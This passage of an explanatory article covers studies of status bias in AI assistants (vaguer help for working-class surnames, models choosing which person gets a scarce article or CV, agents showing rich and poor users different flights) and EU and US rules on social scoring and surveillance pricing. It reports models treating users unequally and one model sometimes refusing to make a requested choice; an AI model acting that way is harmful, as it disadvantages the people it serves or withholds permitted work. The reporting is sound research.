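The difference in helpfulness was smaller, at about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a random pair of answers, one to each group, the answer to the high-status group would be more helpful about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Another language model rated helpfulness, and its ratings agreed only moderately with people's. The newest of the three models, Qwen-3.6, showed no significant difference in tone. These effects are modest, but a service assistant that gave vaguer advice to callers with working-class surnames would be hard to catch, because each answer would look polite and reasonable by itself.

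Other assistants may decide who gets something from their user. In August 2026, *Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan) tested five models by having them act for a professor who could share a paywalled article, a dataset or a CV with only one person. When choosing among four people at different career stages, OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so about 95% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also usually favoured PhD candidates for articles and datasets, but it gave the CV to the tenured professor in 73% of decisions.

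These models hardly ever chose the undergraduate, so they weren't simply helping whoever was most junior. Their explanations for choosing PhD candidates mentioned the importance of a dissertation to a career, while their explanations for choosing professors mentioned credibility and accountability. The models gave these reasons after stating their decisions, so the reasons may not have produced the decisions.

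When the two candidates differed only by country, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini picked the one from the Global South in 75% to 87% of decisions, mostly because of national income. AlDahoul and colleagues estimated that if the two countries had equal incomes, the figure would be 35% for GPT-4o, 48% for Claude and 60% for Gemini. Two small models, Google's Gemma 3n and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the richer region instead, and income explained little of that preference. People can run small models like these on a laptop, so they are natural choices for a private email assistant. Claude sometimes refused to choose, on the grounds that deciding by nationality alone would be discrimination.

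A country's average income is a poor guide to one researcher's needs, since a professor in a poor country may work at a well-funded institute. Still, need is a better tie-breaker than reputation if an assistant has to choose, which it usually doesn't. In a pilot study, AlDahoul and colleagues gave the models one request at a time, and every model granted every request. An article can go to everyone who asks, so the forced choice shows what the models might do when something is scarce, such as when a professor has time for only one meeting.

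### What European law bans

The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied to companies as well as governments since February 2025. An AI system's score violates the ban if it leads to worse treatment in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate.

Ordinary customer scoring can fall outside the Act's ban on social scoring. A simple formula that people wrote, such as ranking customers by last year's spending, may not count as AI under the Act. A shop that uses its own sales records to decide whom to serve first is using the data in the context it came from. A slightly longer wait for help with a pair of shoes is also probably not disproportionate. The Act's high-risk rules don't generally cover customer service either.

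Some of the practices Safdar described look more vulnerable. A phone company that bought data on a family's bedrooms and credit cards, and used it to decide how long they waited to report a fault, would be using information from one part of their lives to treat them worse in another. Marking someone down for complaining about the company's own billing error would be hard to justify. But a regulator might not consider a long wait on the phone serious enough, and its view might well depend on whether the service was essential.

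### American rules on personal prices

American lawmakers have focused on prices. On 12 November 2026, New York City's council voted 44–5 to ban surveillance pricing. EPIC's *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing* describes the practice as using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing. The bill covers shops as well as websites, and the city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each transaction that breaks the rule, according to Kim (2026), in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data*.

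*NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) lists existing bans in Seattle, New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland. New Jersey's law, signed in July, applies to groceries and covers data from cameras and sensors in shops as well as data collected online (MediaPost, *New Jersey Bans 'Surveillance Pricing' For Groceries*, 2026). It also bars new electronic shelf labels for one year (PYMNTS, *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels*, 2026). New York State's legislature passed a ban in June, but the governor had not signed it by mid-November.

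Public evidence that companies set prices this way is limited, as Smalley notes, and many companies deny it. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. It is reasonable to pass the bans before more evidence is available if they put little burden on honest companies, and a shop that doesn't use personal data to set prices has nothing to change.

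New York City's bill exempts discounts and rewards that are "legitimate and transparent", such as loyalty programmes and student discounts. A published loyalty scheme should therefore be exempt, but a secret discount that a phone company offers only to valuable customers who threaten to leave is less likely to count as transparent.

The bill's definition doesn't cover hold times or the quality of the representative who answers, because these aren't prices. A company could charge everyone the same amount and still keep low-scoring customers on hold for an hour. The definition also doesn't seem to cover the personal agents that Priyanshu and colleagues tested. Rich and poor users could have bought any of the 200 flights at the same price, but their agents showed them different flights.
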